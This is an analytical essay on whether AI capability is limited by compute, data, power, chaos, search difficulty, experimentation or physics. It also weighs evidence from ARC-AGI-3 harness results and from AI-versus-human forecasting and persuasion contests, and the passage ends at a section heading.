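A model's performance depends on more than training compute. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives results for one model under two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them.

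Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Its best score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

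OpenAI had described the reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output.

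The harness can't fully explain Astra's result, since Sol had similar memory settings and still did far worse (although on a different set of games). But a forecaster who saw only the Standard score would have underestimated what Astra could do, and closing the gap took no extra processors. It is just as easy to overestimate how much the model improved. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, so part of the improvement came from the change of harness. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like one, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

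### Data, power and memory

Hoffmann's formula includes a constraint besides processors, the amount of training text. If a developer had unlimited compute but only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size term A/N^a would fall toward zero as the number of parameters N grew, but the text term B/D^b would stay at 0.163. That is two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible error, or about half with the corrected values. Keeping the best balance between model size and text takes roughly ten times the text for a hundred times the compute. One of Hoffmann's estimates is that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens to keep that balance.

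The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token once. Developers can also repeat text or use one model to write training material for another, so compute can partly make up for scarce data, though it is unclear how far. Post-training is short of tasks on which a model can practise and be graded. Epoch AI names both high-quality text and these practice environments as possible bottlenecks.

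Processors also need electricity. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Ten times as many of the same chips would draw around 9.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips would reduce this demand, and developers can spread the work over several sites, but someone still has to build the power stations and grid connections.

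Memory is a separate constraint because a processor can only work on numbers that have reached it. To produce one token, a typical model reads each parameter from memory, at about two bytes apiece, and does about two operations with it. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations and read 3 × 10^12 bytes a second. When it serves one user, it can read 1.5 × 10^12 parameters a second, so it does 3 × 10^12 operations a second, or 0.3% of what it can do. Doubling the speed of its arithmetic would not speed up that user's answers. Operators make fuller use of the chip by serving many users at once, so that each read contributes to many answers, but no single answer arrives faster. Memory chips are also made on separate production lines, and a shortage of them can leave a company with fewer working AI systems than its processors would allow.

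The claim that AI is limited only by processors is more reasonable if "processors" includes power and memory, but it still leaves out data and methods.

### Dividing the work

Amdahl's law limits how much adding processors can speed up a task, even when all of them have the power and memory they need. If 95% of the work can run in parallel, ten processors make the task 6.9 times faster and a hundred make it 16.8 times faster, but no number of processors can make it 20 times faster. A system of 100,000 processors reaches even half its ideal speed-up only if no more than about one part in 100,000 of the work must run serially.

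Training a language model comes close to meeting that demand. Each training step has to wait for the previous one, but within a step many processors can work on different pieces of text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of steps grows only as C^0.03, where C is compute, so a thousand times the compute would need just 23% more steps. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more training text than Kaplan, which makes this less favourable because it means either more steps or more text per step. The Transformer also helped, because it can process all the tokens of a training passage together, while an LSTM has to read them one after another.

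Amdahl's law is a weak objection to training larger models, but a much stronger one to the idea that more processors will speed up everything an AI system does. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A research project is similar, because the result of one experiment determines which one to run next. If 5% of the project's time is spent waiting for something that more processors can't speed up, they can make the whole project at most 20 times faster.

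### The bitter lesson

The best reply in favor of processors is that all these complications matter for a few years, but compute matters more over decades. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation have ended up beating methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead, to the dismay of many of those researchers. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. A similar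 change happened in computer vision. Sutton thinks that built-in knowledge always helps at first, which is why researchers keep adding it, but that it later stops helping and hinders progress. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

Results since then have mostly supported him. Ten months after the essay, Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger language models would perform better, and they did. Mertens and colleagues measured a 5,000-fold growth in compute alongside a large rise in the best scores, and they calculate that compute alone could account for the entire rise.

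Sutton's bitter lesson is about which methods to choose, and it only helps once somebody has a method that keeps improving with more compute. Sutton names two, search and learning. People had to invent the particular forms that worked, such as self-play and the Transformer, and more chips alone would not have produced them. His examples also come from fields with a clear measure of success, which much cognitive work lacks. In chess and Go, a program can play itself any number of times, and the result of every game is clear.

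The lesson is also a poor guide to dates. Someone who drew it from Kasparov's defeat in 1997 would have been right to expect search and learning to master Go, but would have had to wait about two decades. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in that time. Sutton attributes the whole pattern to the falling cost of compute, which may not keep falling at the pace of recent years. Mertens and colleagues are unsure whether developers can keep increasing training compute as they have, and think frontier progress may slow significantly if they can't.

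## Limits that more processors may not remove

Some problems might stay almost as hard however much computing power is available. The usual candidates are chaotic systems such as the weather, searches whose difficulty grows very rapidly with their size, facts that require experiments to discover, and the physics of computation.

It's much easier to show that one of these limits exists than to show that it lies near the human level, but skeptics and enthusiasts sometimes treat these as the same question. Some skeptics argue that intelligence must be finite and then suggest that people may already be close to the maximum, while some enthusiasts argue that the physical limits are enormously high and then write as if AI had no limits that mattered. How far a limit lies above human ability also depends on the task. Many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI will ever play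 it better than they do. In chess, the best programs play far better than any person and may still be well short of perfect play.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e that doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. It then stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days

If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely extends the forecast's useful range by about 5 days (1.5 × log₂ 10). A thousand times the precision adds 15 days, and a million times adds 30. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

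More processors can't make the measurements behind a weather forecast more precise, which takes better instruments. They can run the forecast on a finer grid, but a grid ten times finer in all three dimensions has 1,000 times as many cells and usually needs ten times as many time steps, so it takes about 10,000 times the compute. Even with instruments good enough to make full use of that grid, the forecast would extend only about five days further.

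In Sotala's summary, the AI researcher Monica Anderson and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence have turned this into a general argument about intelligence. They argue that being more intelligent brings little benefit past a certain point, because the world is so unpredictable that looking further ahead means evaluating exponentially more possibilities. Some questions do seem impossible for any mind to answer, such as one Sotala borrows from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein about how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

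Sotala replies that people may not be close to such a limit, citing mainly the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which people forecast events such as whether Greece would leave the EU. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. In the first year, the superforecasters' average Brier score (converted to the scale from 0 to 1) was 0.125, against 0.185 for the others. At least some superforecasters worked on their forecasts for only a few hours a day, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If so, forecasting three times as far ahead did not take exponentially more effort.

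This is decent evidence that ordinary forecasters are below the limit, but much weaker evidence of how far the limit lies above the superforecasters. The project chose them by their scores, so luck probably explains part of the first-year gap, and Sotala notes that accuracy on geopolitical questions falls towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead. Some skeptics think that irreducible error leaves even an ideal forecaster little room to improve on the best people. Sotala's argument that an AI could do better rests on memory. By one estimate, people's mental simulations handle about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. He says it is unclear how large an advantage this would give an AI.

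People can also manage some chaotic systems by correcting them repeatedly instead of predicting them far ahead. If someone can measure a system every 1.5 days and push it back on course, an error that doubles in that time never grows much beyond twice its starting size. This works for a spacecraft, whose operators can fire its engines, but not for a hurricane, which nobody can steer. Where people compete, a small gain in foresight can be worth a lot. A trader who can predict next month's harvest five days before everyone else can profit without predicting next year's.

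### Hard search problems

Many problems amount to searching through combinations. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each added choice doubles the work of checking them all. A thousand times as many processors can handle about ten more choices in the same time (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and a million times as many can handle about twenty more.

A better algorithm can greatly reduce the work a problem requires and still leave that work growing exponentially with the problem's size. With the 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem, each extra city slightly more than doubles the work. A thousand times as many processors would therefore let it solve a problem with 49 cities instead of 40 in the same time.

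In practice, people solve much larger cases than that. In 2006, a team found a route through 85,900 points in a chip-manufacturing problem and proved that no route was shorter. They could do this because the problem's structure let them rule out huge groups of routes at once. Researchers also have a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

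The exponential calculation is a serious limit only when a problem has no usable structure and an approximate answer is worthless. Encryption is the best example, because people design it to have both properties. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to break a good cipher is to try the keys, and trying a nearly correct key doesn't reveal that it's close. If an attacker gets a thousand times as many processors, the defender can cancel the advantage by making the key ten bits longer.

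It's hard to know how much of science and engineering resembles encryption and how much resembles planning a delivery route. But this limit is no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level. A person who tried one combination a second would need 34 years to try every combination of 30 yes-or-no choices, while a computer needs about a second. When people do well at hard problems, they do so by finding structure, and no theorem shows that only people can find it.

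### Experiments and missing data

Economists ask how much output rises when a firm adds more of one input and keeps the others fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking the same question about intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks such a system would still have to wait for cells to grow and hardware to arrive, and would sometimes lack the data to answer a question. Particle physicists face this problem now when they have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.

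In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a harsher version of this argument. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He claims that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider. That goes too far, since people sometimes learn a lot from old data. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Still, most physicists accepted the theory only after new observations supported it.

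A hypothetical project in cell biology has ten rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the one before. Each round takes one month of thinking and five months in the laboratory. A faster mind would save at most ten of the project's sixty months if it shortened only the thinking.

| Change | Rounds | Thinking per round | Laboratory per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 month | 5 months | 60 months |
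| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 10 | 0.01 months | 5 months | 50 months |
| Better design also cuts the number of rounds | 4 | 0.01 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| A new technique also shortens each experiment | 4 | 0.01 months | 1 month | 4 months |

Thinking 100 times faster saves only a sixth of the time, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Intelligence helps much more if it changes which experiments people run. Amodei gives this reply to biologists who say that AI can analyze data but can't produce any. He envisions a system that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods of measurement. Over time, he expects such systems to find ways around many obstacles, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

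Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. His evidence is suggestive but not very strong. He points out that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill, but it could also reflect money and well-equipped laboratories. He adds that CRISPR could have come years earlier, because biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s. But in the 1980s they had noticed only a strange repeating pattern in DNA, and it took experiments in the 2000s to establish that the pattern belonged to an immune system.

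Good design can reduce the number of tests an experiment needs. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Instead, a laboratory can number the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and test ten mixtures at the same time. The first mixture contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Each positive result means that the corresponding digit of the infected sample's number is 1, and each negative result means that it is 0, so the ten results together identify the sample.

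No intelligence could guarantee an answer with nine tests, though, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns, too few to tell 1,000 samples apart. Intelligence can therefore remove about 99% of the work in this example, but no more. How much work it could remove from real experiments probably varies a lot between fields.

Simulation has a similar limitation. Kelly argues that a simulation can only run faster than the real thing by leaving something out, and somebody has to check against reality that the missing parts didn't matter. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It can predict in minutes a structure that might have taken months to determine in a laboratory, but it learned to do so from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

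Feedback is scarce in many other kinds of work too. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers performed badly. Forecasters and chess masters repeat the same task and get quick, clear feedback, but an analyst may never learn whether a judgment was right. An AI system trained to do the analyst's job would have the same problem, and a larger data centre wouldn't solve it.

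These bottlenecks mostly limit how fast an AI could learn and get things done. They matter a great deal for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and for predictions that a superhuman AI would cure cancer within weeks. They are weaker evidence about how capable AI could eventually become, since human scientists also have to wait for cells to grow.

### Landauer's bound

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

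1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 600 watts uses 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The comparison is somewhat unfair because one operation can erase many bits. But if each operation erased a thousand bits, the processor would still use about 200,000 times the minimum.

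Engineers will probably run into other problems long before they reach Landauer's bound. Wires take energy to charge, and random heat would cause constant errors in a switch that used close to the minimum energy. But the bound applies only to erasing information, so computers that never erase anything could avoid it in principle, though nobody has built a practical one on a large scale.

Even people who doubt the case for superhuman AI tend to agree that computers can still become much more powerful. In 2016, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave a skeptical talk called *Superintelligence*, the same title as Bostrom's book. In the version published by Idle Words, he says that computers could keep doubling in power for decades before reaching physical limits, unless they reach economic or political limits first.

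Landauer's bound leaves room for far more calculation per watt, but it doesn't show how much ability the extra calculation would produce. Enthusiasts tend to overlook this. If ability stopped improving after another factor of 100 in compute, chips would still be far from the bound. For the same reason, skeptics can't use the bound to argue that ability has a low ceiling.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

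The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these limits in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs a lot of evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that any one slow step can hold up the whole process of improvement, and that hardware will eventually meet physical limits. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

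On ideas, Thorstad cites an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew far more than that, because four decades at that pace is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. If AI systems could do the research, and their number grew anywhere near as fast as chip density, there would be more than enough of them to meet the growing need for researchers. Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer, because someone still has to build factories and test the new chips.

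The argument about linear improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, gaining 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a fixed opponent by ten (counting a draw as half a win). A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in its rating but exponentially in its odds. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so it's unclear what "linear" would mean there.

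Linear improvement can also produce large gains in ability. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly rightly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion. Kurzweil still kept to his date of 2029 because he thought only a few levels remained. Sotala, citing Yudkowsky, notes that the modest difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains suggests that large gains in ability don't always need exponentially more hardware.

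Thorstad's arguments are a good reason to be less confident in a sudden intelligence explosion, but they don't rule out AI slowly surpassing the human level.

### More than one kind of intelligence

Kelly also thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence isn't a single quantity. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, some better than people in many ways but none better at everything.

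Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices. Suppose an AI system scores 100 in mathematics and 20 in reading people's emotions, while a person scores 50 in both. If the two skills count equally, the AI averages 60 and the person 50. If emotions count three times as much as mathematics, the AI's average falls to 40 and the person's stays at 50. They conclude that a silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does a high IQ test score prove that the system has it.

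This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend a single curve of intelligence past a line marked "human". It matters less for the claim that AI could become much more capable than people. Comparisons don't always need a single scale, because a system that scored higher than people in both skills would come out ahead under any weighting. AGI also doesn't require a system to be better than people at everything.

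Kelly also argues that no system will be better at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and can't optimize every dimension at once. That's true for a fixed budget. With a larger budget, they can often improve several dimensions together, or put many specialized programs in one data centre and send each problem to the right one. His analogy is that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, but two programs are usually much easier to combine than a crane and a sewing machine.

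Kelly then asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. He argues that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence is probably finite too, and sees no evidence that the limit lies far above us. His own examples partly answer the question, since people turned out to be nowhere near the maximum in arithmetic and memory, and the same has proved true of chess. Where machines haven't yet passed the best people, someone who thinks the limit is close has to argue for it one ability at a time.

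## A confident prediction of a low ceiling, and its tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a nearby limit on specific abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The forecasting prediction can be tested soon because contests between people and AI systems finish every few months, while most claims about the ceiling will take decades to check, if anyone can check them at all.

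### People and their tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system should be compared with a person who uses AI, rather than with an unaided brain, as is usual. Modern people differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that biology doesn't constrain human ability, and they regard AI as one more tool.

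This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that slow neurons settle the matter, but it can make human ability look better than it is. The two authors concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair then plays as well as the program, and the person contributes nothing. People with AI can always match AI by copying its answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether their own ability is near a limit.

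They attribute AI's superiority in chess to speed. People are slow, and chess, unlike most other work, rewards fast calculation. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest. They therefore expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks.

They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and much of their essay is about how slowly businesses and governments put new abilities to use. They predict a limit for forecasting because events themselves are unpredictable, which would hold back any forecaster.

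### How irreducible error could stop AI at the human level

Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, a president has a 70% chance of re-election. The best possible forecast, 70%, has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and an expert who says 60% averages 0.22. A perfect AI could improve on the expert by only 0.01, and it would take thousands of similar questions to detect the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many tasks are like this, with human performance "essentially near that limit".

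But how much error is irreducible depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally common situations, and that someone who read the local polls could tell them apart. The president wins 95% of the time in one and 45% in the other. A forecaster who reads the polls would have an average score of (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 = 0.1475, about 30% below the apparent limit.

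Speed might matter here after all. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes an AI system doing in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. The author now thinks that people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time for. If so, some of the error that looks like chance comes from unread documents. This is an insider's impression, however, not a measurement of the effect's size.

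Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful than a short summary of their prediction suggests. They say they can't be certain, are describing a median outcome, and haven't tried to put probabilities on it. They also admit that the prediction needs sharpening, because it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience. That allowance could decide whether the prediction fails. If an AI beat professional forecasters in every contest purely because it was better calibrated, a defender could say that it had only corrected a minor weakness.

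### Professional forecasters against bots

The contest closest to what they describe is FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots. The bots use language models to research questions and give probabilities. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

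Metaculus then combined each side into a team, using the median forecast on yes-or-no questions. For the bot team, it took the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Picking the ten best on the shared questions would have included some bots that were merely lucky on them.

The bot team scored −1.25 points per question against the Pros (95% confidence interval: −4.87 to 2.37), where a negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100, so on a yes-or-no question −1.25 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 99% as much probability as the Pros did. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which means they gave it about 82% as much probability.

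In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros were ahead by 0.26 points per question.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
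| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Neither 2026 result refutes the prediction. Even at the top of the spring interval, 2.37 points, the bots would have given only about 2% more probability to what happened, which few people would call a meaningful advantage. The summer result is less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of about six points either way, so either side could still have a modest lead.

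The individual results favor the Pros more clearly. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, so Metaculus puts more weight on the team results.

The prediction is about geopolitical events, but the questions also cover other subjects. In spring the bots did better than the Pros on questions with a numerical answer (3.47 points) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Questions about elections and wars are mostly yes-or-no or multiple-choice. But only nine of the questions in this breakdown were multiple-choice, and Metaculus warns against giving these differences much weight.

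The prediction has held so far, but these results only weakly support it. Bots went from far behind people to roughly level with them in about a year. A forecaster who thought bots would soon overtake people would have expected the same scores at this stage.

### A comparison with superforecasters from 2024

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

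Some of the benchmark's questions are generated automatically from published data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and these suit an AI because it can look up long histories of the data very quickly. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second group.

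The weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses statistics to estimate how they would do on later questions, and acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

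Someone writing under the name Dominus raises another problem in *The copier line* (2026). For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and a system can do quite well by copying it. Dominus calculates that none of 527 forecasters had beaten that price by 11 August, after allowing for the number of tests, since with so many a few would seem to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The prices may already be near the limit of what anyone can know, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, or the best forecasters may have a small advantage that would take more questions to detect.

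### The Cup that a bot won

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. A bot was leading the Summer Cup in August. On 5 September, a bot won a Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

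The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. It was also leading a separate contest for bots at the time, which suggests that its win was not just luck.

Still, the Cup is a poor test of the prediction. Entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and they don't forecast as teams, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams. Luck also matters when there are so few questions and hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches.

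The win also resolved a forecast about AI. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Because a bot won, that forecast has a Brier score of (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72 and a logarithmic score of −1.90, both much worse than the scores for a 50% forecast.

The win is substantial evidence that the forecasters were miscalibrated, but a single outcome isn't enough to conclude that they were. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the forecasters are well calibrated and that they underrate AI so badly that events they put at 15% happen 45% of the time. The win is three times as likely under the second hypothesis, so it should raise that person's credence in that hypothesis from 50% to 75%.

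The same forecasters had given a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030. Liang's win settled that question too, giving their forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Determining whether forecasters regularly underrate AI requires a longer record.

### Does progress flatten at the human level?

Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he says he has thought about this prediction longer than about any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He proposes using it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, there may be something special about the human level, and AI might also stop there in persuasion and research. If it keeps improving far past them, people should expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer should start to emerge within a year and be decisive after two.

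If AI goes far past the best people at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one of the two tasks they chose as good cases for a human-level limit, which would weaken their view of other tasks. A plateau near the human level would be harder to interpret. Chance limits forecasts of elections but not proofs in mathematics, so AI could stop at the human level in one and go far beyond it in the other. AI systems might also stall because they rely on market prices and news reports that already contain the best human judgments.

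In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass top forecasters at about 70%. He is answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets were only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film earnings. Reeves takes this as a sign that the rest of the error may be irreducible.

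Alexander replies that sports are an unusually bad guide, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. In the sports data, the markets beat guessing 50% every time by only 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat it by 0.13. The gap is good evidence that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast better than the professionals. If every question were as easy as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, a forecaster who always said 1% would beat guessing 50% by almost 0.25 and have almost no room to improve.

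He also makes admittedly rough estimates of where the limit might be, on a scale that puts the average person at 0, professional superforecasters at about 35 and a perfect score at 100. If AI improved on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would score 56. If it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, claims to have improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65. Alexander gets these figures by assuming the size of the improvement that they're supposed to help estimate, so they illustrate his view more than they support it.

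By November he was writing in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top people on traditional questions. "Equal" fits the FutureEval results better than "beat". He also says AI is less proven on some kinds of question, including conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and the experts he spoke to thought top superforecasters were still ahead. AI is also less proven on forecasts over many years, since four-month contests can't test them.

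### Persuading people against their own interest

Most experiments on persuasion don't meet the condition in Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study of how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, participants had nothing at stake and only said whether they believed a claim after talking to the model. In others, the cost to participants was small, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give to charity without any AI, so these tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

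Their objection also applies to more impressive results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

On the most natural reading, the donation result doesn't refute the prediction, because donating money isn't clearly acting against one's own self-interest. Donors end up poorer, but those who care about the cause get something they wanted and may be glad of it afterwards. If the AI simply explained the charity better than the canvassers did, it helped people act on their own values. A clearer case of acting against self-interest would be a fraud victim who hands over their savings and regrets it on learning the facts.

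The result weakens the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion because they thought people were already close to its limit. Canvassers raise money for a living, and if AI can nearly triple their results, they were far from the limit of that task. People may be much harder to persuade when their own interests are at stake, but that claim would need its own evidence, since swindlers do sometimes talk people out of their life savings.

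Even if the prediction is correct, it may be little comfort, because an AI no more persuasive than a skilled swindler in any single conversation could hold a million conversations at once. Narayanan and Kapoor treat limited patience as a minor human weakness, but it may be one of the main constraints on a fraudster.

### Wording that could be tested

The forecasting prediction has no date, no threshold for "meaningfully" and no clear rule about which tools people may use. Narayanan and Kapoor allow "simple automated tools", which might or might not include a language model. This ambiguity has become a serious problem because professional forecasters now work with AI. Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the startup Mantic who treats his company's AI like another professional. A team of such people could hardly fall far behind AI, since they could copy its forecasts.

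A testable version of the prediction would be: "Before the end of 2028, no team of AI systems will beat ten professional forecasters by 10 points or more per question over a season of at least 300 questions about elections, wars and treaties. The professionals may use search engines and spreadsheets but no language models." Ten points is half the Pros' lead in the second quarter of 2025. If scores varied as much as they did in spring 2026, 300 questions would give a 95% interval of about two points either way. If the forecast included a probability, anyone could score it at the end of 2028.

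Persuasion is harder to test. Researchers could give each participant £20 to keep, then have an AI or a professional salesperson try to talk them into handing it back, with no benefit to the participant or any good cause. They would give both persuaders the same amount of time, compare how many people gave up the money, then explain the experiment and ask who regretted it. But losing £20 is very different from doing something dangerous, and researchers couldn't ethically raise the stakes much. Testing the most worrying version of the claim would probably require studying real frauds.

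## How much confidence an argument about the ceiling can support

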